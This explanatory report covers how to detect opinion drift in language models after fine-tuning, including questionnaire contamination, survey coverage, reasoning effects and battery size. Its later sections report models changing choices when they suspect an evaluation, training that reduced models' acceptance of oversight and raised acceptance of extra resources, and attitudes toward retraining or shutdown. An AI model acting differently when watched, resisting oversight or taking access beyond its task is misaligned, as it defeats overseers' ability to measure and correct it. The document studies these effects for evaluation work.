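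A small free-text sample can test that expectation. The developer might take the ten survey items whose answers shifted most and ask both versions of the model to explain each issue to a student, draft a short article about it and answer a casual question about it. If readers who don't know which version wrote each reply find the same shift, the developer can conclude that it reaches users in those tasks. If they find no shift, it may be confined to the survey.

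The sample should also include randomly chosen items whose forced-choice answers did not move, since only they can reveal drift that the forced-choice format missed. Suppose the developer checks 30 of them and finds no change in free text. If a share p of all the unmoved items had changed, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be about (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than a tenth changed, provided the readers would have noticed a change. In a battery with 300 unmoved items, up to 28 could still have changed.

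## Does it matter that models have seen the questionnaires before?

A model may give the same answers to some items after an edit because it learned stock answers to them in training. Earlier exposure to the questions, known as contamination, can also make a model's opinions appear to have drifted when they haven't. Researchers have good evidence that models learned popular psychological questionnaires in training, but much less evidence that they learned opinion polls.

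### Four kinds of exposure

A model may have seen the wording of the items. It may also have learned the scoring rules, such as which MFQ-30 items count towards loyalty. It may have learned typical answers, such as how Republicans answer Pew's questions about guns or where earlier chatbots scored on the Political Compass. The data used for the edit may also contain items from the battery, or questions derived from them.

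Exposure to a questionnaire's wording probably does little harm by itself. Exposure to typical answers is a bigger concern because the model can repeat them. Scoring rules matter mainly for questionnaires that produce a profile, since most poll questions aren't scored. Overlap between the questionnaire and the data used for the edit is the easiest kind of exposure to check, because the developer has that data.

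### What 21 models knew about four questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used four questionnaires: the MFQ-30, the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) for personality, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) for basic values, and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3) for traits such as manipulativeness.

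The researchers tested memory for wording by giving each model a questionnaire's name and an item's number, asking for the exact text, and measuring how close the response was in meaning to the real item. They also hid the most informative word in each item and asked the model to supply it. To test knowledge of the scoring, they asked which trait each item measures and how many points each answer earns. Finally, they gave the model a target score and asked it to choose the answer that would produce that score.

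The table gives averages across the 21 models. For both similarity and F1, a measure of accuracy, higher is better and the maximum is 1. The figures in brackets show how similar the items are to a short description of the trait they measure.

| Questionnaire | Similarity to real wording | Hidden word supplied | Item matched to trait (F1) | Error on points per answer | Error in hitting target score |
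|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.36 (0.32) | 34% | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| PVQ-40 | 0.37 (0.41) | 57% | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| MFQ-30 | 0.17 (0.30) | 35% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SD-3 | 0.24 (0.19) | 31% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

On average, the models matched items to traits with an F1 of 0.94 and supplied the hidden word 39% of the time, though GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When asked for a particular score, the strongest models came within about 0.1 points of it, whereas random choices would miss by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale and 2.2 on a six-point one. Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires, especially the BFI-44 and PVQ-40, are strongly contaminated.

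Some of these results are weaker evidence of memory than they look. The models' attempts had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real wording, while the trait descriptions scored 0.32, so a typical attempt was no closer to the item than a generic description would have been. Some models did reproduce the text closely, however. On the BFI-44, GPT-5 reached 0.67, and another model rated GPT-5's attempts 5.74 out of 6 for similarity to the originals.

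A model can also guess a hidden word from the rest of the item. One PVQ-40 item describes someone who thinks it is important to be rich, then adds that he wants a lot of money, which would give away "rich". Han and colleagues had no uncontaminated model, so they used the scores of the weakest models they tested as a rough baseline, which was already 41% on the PVQ-40.

A model may match an item to a trait simply because it understands the item. Someone who had never seen the BFI-44 could tell that having "a forgiving nature" relates to agreeableness. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make the traits and values less obvious. They report the results in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, a later version of their paper *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*. The F1 for recognising the traits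 and values fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on the BFI-44 and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the PVQ-40. The rewritten items were new, so most of this recognition must come from understanding.

A model needs to remember even less of the questionnaire to hit a target score, because the prompt named the trait and the score to aim for. A large Qwen3 model filled in only 18% of the hidden words correctly and often misstated how many points each answer was worth, yet it came within 0.12 points of the target on average. The test shows that a model can produce a profile on request, but it doesn't show that models do this without being asked.

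The MFQ-30 was less affected by prior exposure than the personality and values questionnaires. Models were worse at reproducing its text, assigning points to its answers and choosing answers to reach a target score. Han and colleagues suggest that the MFQ-30 appears less often online, and note that its main paper has about a third as many citations as the BFI's.

### What models know about poll answers

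Han and colleagues tested no opinion polls, and none of their tasks measured knowledge of typical answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues asked models to predict how 22 groups of Americans had answered about 500 OpinionQA questions, then measured the Wasserstein distance between each prediction and the group's real answers. The average distance was 0.178 when every option got the same probability, and 0.138 for the best result from a prompted model. A fresh sample of the same respondents would have been 0.031 away.

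A model that had memorized Pew's results for each group should have done far better. But the four models in this test date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have memorized more. A model may also have learned the national result, which news reports repeat, but not the figures for each group.

Models seem to have learned roughly how groups differ. Choi and colleagues prompted models to answer as a young person, a right-wing person and so on, as a temporary stand-in for editing them. They compared the resulting shifts in values with real group differences in the European Social Survey, using a measure that is 1 when the patterns match and −1 when they are opposite. The average was 0.60 on the PVQ-40, but −0.03 when they instead measured how likely the models were to write particular replies to real requests. The models could fill in a questionnaire much as a given group would, but their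 likely replies to users did not shift in the same way.

### What exposure does to a before-and-after comparison

Suppose a model repeats a stock answer to a question on the death penalty a share m of the time. Otherwise, it answers as it would answer an unfamiliar question on the same subject. If s is the rate of support in its stock answers and v is the rate in its other answers, then

measured support = m × s + (1 − m) × v

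If the edit leaves m and s unchanged, subtracting the first result from the second removes the stock answers' contribution. In that sense, exposure cancels. But it also shrinks any real change, because

measured change = (1 − m) × change in v

Suppose a model gives the stock answer "oppose" 60% of the time, both before and after an edit. If the edit raises support in the other answers from 50% to 70%, measured support rises only from 20% to 28%, so the developer sees 8 points of drift instead of 20. If the model always gave the stock answer, the developer would see no drift.

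The edit may also change how often the model uses the stock answer. If fine-tuning weakens its memory of the questionnaire, so that m falls from 60% to 40% while v stays at 50%, measured support rises from 20% to 30%. The survey then shows 10 points of drift, although the model's answers to unfamiliar questions have not changed.

Han and colleagues' results do not give a value for m. A model that can recite an item may still answer it much as it would a new one.

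### When an edit changes how a model treats a test

The clearest evidence that an edit can change answers to a recognisable questionnaire comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Choi and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the PVQ-40 and calculated how much of the variation in a model's item scores depended on which value each item was about. After tuning, this share rose from 42% to 61% on the original items but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten ones. Tuning apparently made the models answer more consistently when it was obvious what the items measured. With only four pairs of models, this could be chance, and the BFI-44 showed no consistent pattern.

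Instruction tuning also affected questionnaire answers differently from replies to realistic requests. On the PVQ-40, scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the models' likely replies to the requests, the same values rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. The difference in format may explain part of this gap, and instruction tuning is a much bigger change than making an assistant friendlier. Even so, the result suggests that an agreeableness edit could teach a model how an agreeable person fills in the BFI-44 without making it much more agreeable to users.

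Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, even when the test is not a familiar questionnaire. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure does not measure how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

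Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring this. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity looked for signs that the model had treated a situation as a test and had made a substantive choice differently because of it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed these signs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

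Those audits did not use opinion polls, but a question about abortion with lettered options looks much more like a test than an ordinary request. If a model answers more cautiously when it classifies a prompt as a likely test, and an edit makes it do so more often, its survey answers will become more neutral, and subtraction will not remove the effect.

### When the edit's own data overlaps with the battery

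Chen and colleagues built IdeoINST, a political training set, by expanding OpinionQA, so the two overlap by design. For each topic, they started a pool with 37 to 165 OpinionQA questions, then repeatedly showed GPT-4 five questions from the pool and asked for 20 more. They rejected any new question worded too similarly to one already in the pool, but this filter can miss a question that means the same thing in different words.

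OpinionQA therefore can't independently test an edit that uses IdeoINST. If the training data covers immigration, a shift on OpinionQA's immigration questions may show only that the model learned its training answers. Questions on other topics provide better evidence, but the training questions still resemble OpinionQA's in form, and some include the answer options. The model may have learned to give slanted answers to questions that look like those in a Pew survey, in which case OpinionQA would overstate the drift in ordinary conversation.

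Zhang and colleagues trained models on IdeoINST and tested them on 100 questions per topic from the same set. They also used two quizzes written by other people, the Political Compass and an IDRlabs test. But they added text before and after each quiz question to make it resemble IdeoINST, so the format of these tests was less independent of the training data than their content was.

Some researchers now fine-tune models directly on survey answers. Suh and colleagues trained four models to reproduce how different groups of Americans had answered 3,229 Pew questions, so that the models could help pollsters try out new surveys. Although they excluded every poll that OpinionQA draws on, training still cut the distance between the models' predictions and people's answers on OpinionQA by about a third or more. Llama-3-70B's distance, for example, fell from 0.138 to 0.094.

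Removing exact copies of the test questions is therefore not enough to make a test independent. If a developer edits one of these models for agreeableness, its OpinionQA answers might also change because the edit partly undid its survey training. Suh and colleagues list two similar projects that trained models on the World Values Survey, which supplied part of GlobalOpinionQA. Before choosing a battery, a developer should check whether the starting model was trained on surveys, and search the edit's training data for questions that match the battery in wording or meaning.

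### Which remedies help

Paraphrasing is the easiest remedy. It can stop a model from matching an item word for word, but the model may still recognise the subject and give its usual answer. Choi and colleagues went further, replacing "is talkative", for instance, with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say. Answers to the rewritten BFI-44 items depended much less on which trait the item measured, and the questionnaires' results moved closer to those from realistic requests.

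However, rewriting can change what an item measures. For example, an item about talkativeness that is reworded to describe someone who keeps talking after everyone else has finished may also measure whether that person is tiresome. Political items are even harder to disguise, since a question about the death penalty has to mention it in some form. Paraphrases are therefore most useful alongside the original items. If an edit changes the model's answers to one set much more than the other, the developer has reason to suspect that earlier exposure to the originals is affecting the result.

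If a poll was conducted after a model's training ended, the model can't have been trained on its results, and often wasn't trained on its wording either. But pollsters repeat many questions to follow trends, so a new poll may contain old questions. Even new wording may not help much if the model can apply what it learned from similar surveys. After training on Pew polls, Suh and colleagues' models also did better on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Later models may also have been trained on the new poll.

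Unpublished items give better protection. Their main disadvantage is usually the lack of human answers for comparison, but a before-and-after test doesn't need those. Outsiders can't check secret items, however, so a developer might publish some and keep the rest private. Private items can also help estimate how much of an opinion shift exposure hides. In the death-penalty example, a well-matched private question would show the full 20-point shift, while the public one showed 8 points.

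Choi and colleagues favour questionnaires based on how people actually use models. They used Value Portrait, a set of 520 replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. One request asks about wedding etiquette when the groom's father may die close to the date, and one reply suggests cancelling for now out of respect for the family. In the first version of the study, ten models rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. The resulting rankings of each model's personality traits often differed from those on the BFI-44. For GPT-4.1, the two trait rankings correlated at only 0.30, while its value rankings on Value Portrait and the PVQ-40 correlated at 0.88.

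Models could hardly identify which trait or value a Value Portrait reply was meant to measure, with an F1 of about 0.09. That makes it hard for a model to choose replies that fit a particular profile, but it could also mean that some replies measure their traits poorly. Value Portrait linked replies to traits and values using ratings from just 46 people. With 520 replies and 15 traits and values, about 170 of the 7,800 possible links would pass its test by chance even if none were real. Some links are real, since ratings from other people partly reproduced the grouping by value, but a change on a few replies would be weak evidence that a trait had changed.

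*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, also recommends behavioural tests close to real tasks. Value Portrait does not measure political opinions, so a developer checking for drift would need a test more like IssueBench, which contains writing requests from real users. Both sets are public, so later models may train on them too. A developer could therefore regularly add recent requests from its own users, with their permission, and give them to both the original and the edited model.

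## Which changes of opinion can a battery miss?

Suppose the developer of the agreeable model runs a balanced battery, checks it against free text and finds no change. The edit may still have shifted opinions that no item covered, or shifted opinions only in a language or setting the developer didn't test. The shift may also have been too small to detect with that number of items.

### Subjects, countries and languages

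The European Social Survey gives an idea of what pollsters usually ask. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares models' answers with those of the survey's respondents on 42 items from 12 domains: trust in other people, trust in institutions, political attitudes, political efficacy (whether people feel they can influence politics), well-being, immigration, social values, national attachment, health, religion, safety and income. The list does not include foreign policy, science or the treatment of animals, so a model's answers about animal experiments could reverse without changing its answers to any of the 42 items.

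Political batteries are often even narrower. OpinionQA and TwinViews concentrate on American disputes, and many scores put all the answers on a single left–right scale. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, tested how well such a scale describes people. They combined 1,299 items from nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies, then placed 1.14 million people on four dimensions: social liberalism, economic left–right, commitment to democracy, and hostility to elites.

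In the United States, people's social and economic positions correlate at 0.70, so a single left–right scale captures much of both. In the median country the correlation is −0.015, so a person's social views barely predict their economic ones. Of the 81 countries with data on all four dimensions (social issues, economics, democracy and elites), 39 are most divided over democracy or elites, which a left–right scale leaves out. Iraq, for example, is near the 15th percentile for division on social and economic questions but at the 93rd for division over elites.

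A left–right score could hide drift in the same way. An edit that makes a model warmer might also make it more trusting of politicians and courts, without moving it left or right. A developer could check for this with items from the combined bank, which has 208 to 294 usable items for each dimension. OpinionQA has slightly more questions in total, but the bank includes questions that pollsters wrote for Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Arab world.

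The bank also provides a human scale. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman estimated from people's answers how strongly each item reflects its dimension, and released the estimates. A developer can therefore place the original and edited models on the same scale and express the difference in human standard deviations. Shifts in opposite directions can still cancel out in this score, and two of the dimensions combine separate attitudes. Hostility to elites, for example, mixes a belief that corruption is common with distrust of institutions. The researchers left 345 items out of all four dimensions, so the scale doesn't cover them, but a developer can still compare the two models' answers to each one.

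The bank has few questions about economics. The Afrobarometer has no left–right economic item, and many countries have only one question about redistribution. The results also depend on how the direction of each item is coded. Correcting the direction of 277 items changed the researchers' estimates more than any choice they made about the statistical model. An item coded in the wrong direction would make a leftward shift count as a rightward one in a signed lean score, though it wouldn't affect item movement.

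A battery can also miss changes of opinion on issues that arose after its questions were written. OpinionQA's latest poll dates from 2021, so it has no questions about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine or the chatbots that became popular after that year. The World Values Survey wave that most researchers use ran from 2017 to 2022. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, point out that part of its fieldwork took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they used the European Social Survey's 2023–24 wave instead. Half the sources in the combined bank date from 2022 or later, but the oldest is from 2013.

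Many studies ask their questions only in English, even when they compare models with people who speak other languages. Wightman and her co-authors, for example, used only English to compare models with respondents in 30 countries. There is some evidence that results in one language partly predict results in others. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, all five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, although some moved much further between languages than others. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, political personas assigned by prompt in 14 languages usually kept their positions relative to one another. The researchers conclude that the models probably arrange political positions in broadly the same way in every language.

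Non-response can differ far more between languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites an audit in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English. None of these comparisons shows whether an edit has the same effect in every language. If the agreeable model's training replies are all in English but many of its users write in Spanish, the developer should also ask it some of the items in Spanish, preferably using the survey programme's own translation.

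A battery that never asks the model to answer as different kinds of people can also miss changes in how it does so. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers, then prompted them to respond as people from 14 countries. Fine-tuning brought all six models' answers closer to those of real respondents on average, but it also made their answers for different countries much more alike, which the average did not show. On a scale where 0 means identical answers for every country and real respondents score 37.9, one version of Gemma 2 fell from 17.5 to 0.5.

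### Attitudes that polls made for people leave out

Even the whole bank would miss some changes, because they concern the model itself. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues steered three small open models towards claiming to be conscious. They built the steering direction from 3,096 prompts with replies that either affirmed or denied consciousness. The data came from *The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which is about the preferences of models that claim to be conscious.

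On a scale from 0 to 10, steering raised the models' average rating of their own mind from 2.17 to 7.04. An ordinary opinion poll has no item that would measure this change directly. Pollsters ask about matters on which respondents might disagree, and they assume that respondents are conscious. They also have no reason to ask whether a respondent would object to being retrained, copied or switched off.

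Some surveys do ask about AI consciousness. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked members of the public and people who work with AI whether models are or will become conscious, and whether they should have legal protections like human rights. About half of the respondents strongly rejected both ideas. A question about whether chatbots are conscious might indirectly detect the change in the steered models, because they rated chatbots in general almost the same as themselves (6.95). But such questions measure opinions about AI, so they would reveal little about how a model wants developers to treat it.

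The steering also changed answers to questions that pollsters do ask. Kim and colleagues gave the models 95 items on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average answer on whether there is life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53, and belief in God rose from +0.03 to +0.52. A battery with a section on religion would have detected a change, but one limited to taxes and immigration might have missed it.

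Response style may account for part of this. After steering, the average ratings of mind for technology, chatbots, animals, natural objects and humans all fell between 6.8 and 7.6, and the rating for humans had barely changed from 7.0. A model that had started answering "about 7" to every such question would produce a similar pattern. A few control questions with obviously low answers would help distinguish this response style from a change in beliefs about minds.

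Developers who want items about the model's own situation have to write them or borrow them from AI researchers. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses trade-offs written for AI systems to test whether models' preferences are coherent. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs, and another 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both sets matter especially for the agreeable model. It might accept correction more readily than before, but it might also accept extra access when a user offers it, because declining would seem impolite.

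### When the average stays still

Kaplan's experiments also show how an average can hide a real change. They tested whether a model behaved as its developers intended, not its political opinions. In the preliminary test, which trained the Qwen3.5-9B model on harmful medical advice, the average score over seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. That average hid a fall of about 16 points in the score for accepting oversight and the 18-point fall in the score for declining extra resources.

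An average can hide large changes even when they don't cancel out. If two scores out of seven fall by 18 and 16 points and the other five stay the same, the average falls by only 4.9 points, well inside that interval. A battery with 20 topics would dilute a change on one topic even more.

When topics are examined separately, the largest shift will often be partly due to chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two behaviours that had stood out and tested them again. The fall on extra resources shrank from 18 points to 12 but remained clear. The fall on oversight shrank from 16 points to about 3, which could have been chance. Similarly, if nuclear power shows the largest shift among 20 opinion topics, the developer should confirm it with new questions about nuclear power before reporting it.

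### Drift that reasoning hides

Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and this reasoning hid most of the effect of its training. Kaplan trained copies of the model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of harmful answers, and compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the model declined extra resources, and how often it gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

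| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model seemed to change little until nearly all of the training data was harmful advice. With reasoning off, the change grew steadily with the share of harmful advice, as did readings of the model's internal activations. Very little reasoning was enough to hide the change. In a separate run with the copy trained on 75% harmful advice, the fall was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning, though this limit usually cut the model off before it finished.

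Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the influence of the model's earlier safety training. Part of the effect comes from the limits of the scale, because reasoning brought every copy close to a perfect score and left little room for differences.

The first explanation could apply to an agreeableness edit, which a developer would often train on plain replies without reasoning. The second is less certain to apply. Developers train models thoroughly to refuse harmful requests, but they don't usually train them to hold a particular view on nuclear power, so there may be no settled opinion for reasoning to restore. Reasoning might instead return the model to a neutral answer, which would also hide drift. Kaplan's effect sizes are a poor guide to how much opinions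 would change, because the training was deliberately harmful. But running a battery with reasoning both on and off takes little extra work, and a developer who runs it only one way won't know how the model answers in the other setting.

### How many items does it take?

A battery can also miss drift because it is too short. Suppose each item has a shift on a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15 across items, and the items are independent of one another. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the smallest average shift that n items can detect is

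smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15/√n = 0.42/√n

The multiplier of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which comes from the chance of detection. Kaplan uses the same multiplier. The last column of the table is for the case where related items triple the variance of the average.

| Items | Comparable battery | Smallest detectable shift, independent items | With three times the variance |
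|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | MFQ-30 | 0.077 | 0.133 |
| 62 | Political Compass Test | 0.053 | 0.092 |
| 441 | – | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| 1,500 | OpinionQA | 0.011 | 0.019 |

A shift of 0.077 is about a third of a step on a five-point scale. If an edit moved the average answer by a quarter of a step, a 30-item battery would miss it more than a third of the time. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many items, because the smallest detectable shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

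The independent figures are too optimistic for most real batteries, because answers to related questions tend to move together. If a battery consists of groups of m items, and the shifts within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Correlation between items increases the number needed by a factor called the design effect. In Kaplan's data, which had six paraphrases of each question, this factor was as high as 3. At that level, detecting an average shift of 0.02 takes about 1,323 items instead of 441. Different questions on one topic are less alike than paraphrases, but there are usually more of them, so their design effect can be nearly as large. For example, it is 2.9 for groups of 20 items with a correlation of 0.1.

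These figures are for conclusions about opinions in general. Showing only that the answers to these particular items changed takes far fewer items.

A large battery can also miss a change confined to a few items. If the answers to 10 items about nuclear power each shift by half the scale and the answers to the other 1,490 stay the same, the average shifts by 0.003, far less than even 1,500 items can detect. Testing those 10 items separately would easily reveal the change, since 10 independent items can detect an average shift of 0.13.

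When a battery detects no shift, the developer should report how large a shift it could have missed. Kaplan does this by giving the smallest range centered on zero that contains the result's 90% confidence interval. Suppose 62 independent items show an average shift of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√62, or 0.019, so the interval runs from −0.021 to +0.041. The developer can then say that any average shift is probably smaller than 0.041, which is more informative than saying there was no drift.

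Such a bound applies only to the settings and subjects tested. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the copy trained on correct advice. That result was accurate for that setting, but with reasoning off the gap was 30 points.

### Choosing items for the agreeable model

For the agreeableness edit, the developer needs items close to the target, items about opinions far from it, and neutral controls. The numbers below are one workable choice.

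| Group | Number | Examples | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the target | 40 | Sympathy for other people, treatment of refugees, readiness to be overruled | The edit worked, or its effect spread to related opinions |
| Distant opinions | 480, in 12 topics of 40 | Nuclear power, voting systems, corruption, alternative medicine | Opinion drift, if the controls stay still |
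| Neutral controls | 60, in opposed pairs | Cats and dogs, jigsaw puzzles, board games | A change in response style or a general effect of training |

Some close items should test agreeableness directly. Others should cover opinions that would reasonably change if a model became kinder or more polite, and the developer should report this second group separately. Some of the second group could come from 21 items in the European Social Survey. Each briefly describes a fictional person, and respondents say how much they resemble that person. The items about caring for others are closely related to agreeableness, while those about wealth are less so.

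The distant opinions should cover more than party politics, because the models trained on food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine became more credulous about health while their political scores barely moved. The combined survey bank has items on democracy and elites, which get little coverage in most political quizzes. Under the earlier assumptions, all 480 distant items could detect an average shift as small as 0.019, and the 40 items on any one topic could detect a shift of 0.066. Both figures would be higher if the items were related to one another.

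If 12 topics are each tested at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²) even if no opinion has changed. The developer can guard against this by randomly splitting each topic's items into two halves, using one to find topics that may have shifted and the other to confirm them. Splitting lowers sensitivity, because the smallest shift that 20 items can detect is about 0.094.

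Before making the edit, the developer should try the items on the original model and replace most of those for which the model is nearly certain of one answer, because they detect small shifts poorly. After that, the developer should keep the list, grouping and scoring rules fixed. If users later complain that the edited model has odd views on zoning, the developer can add questions about zoning but should report them separately from the original battery, because the complaint prompted them.
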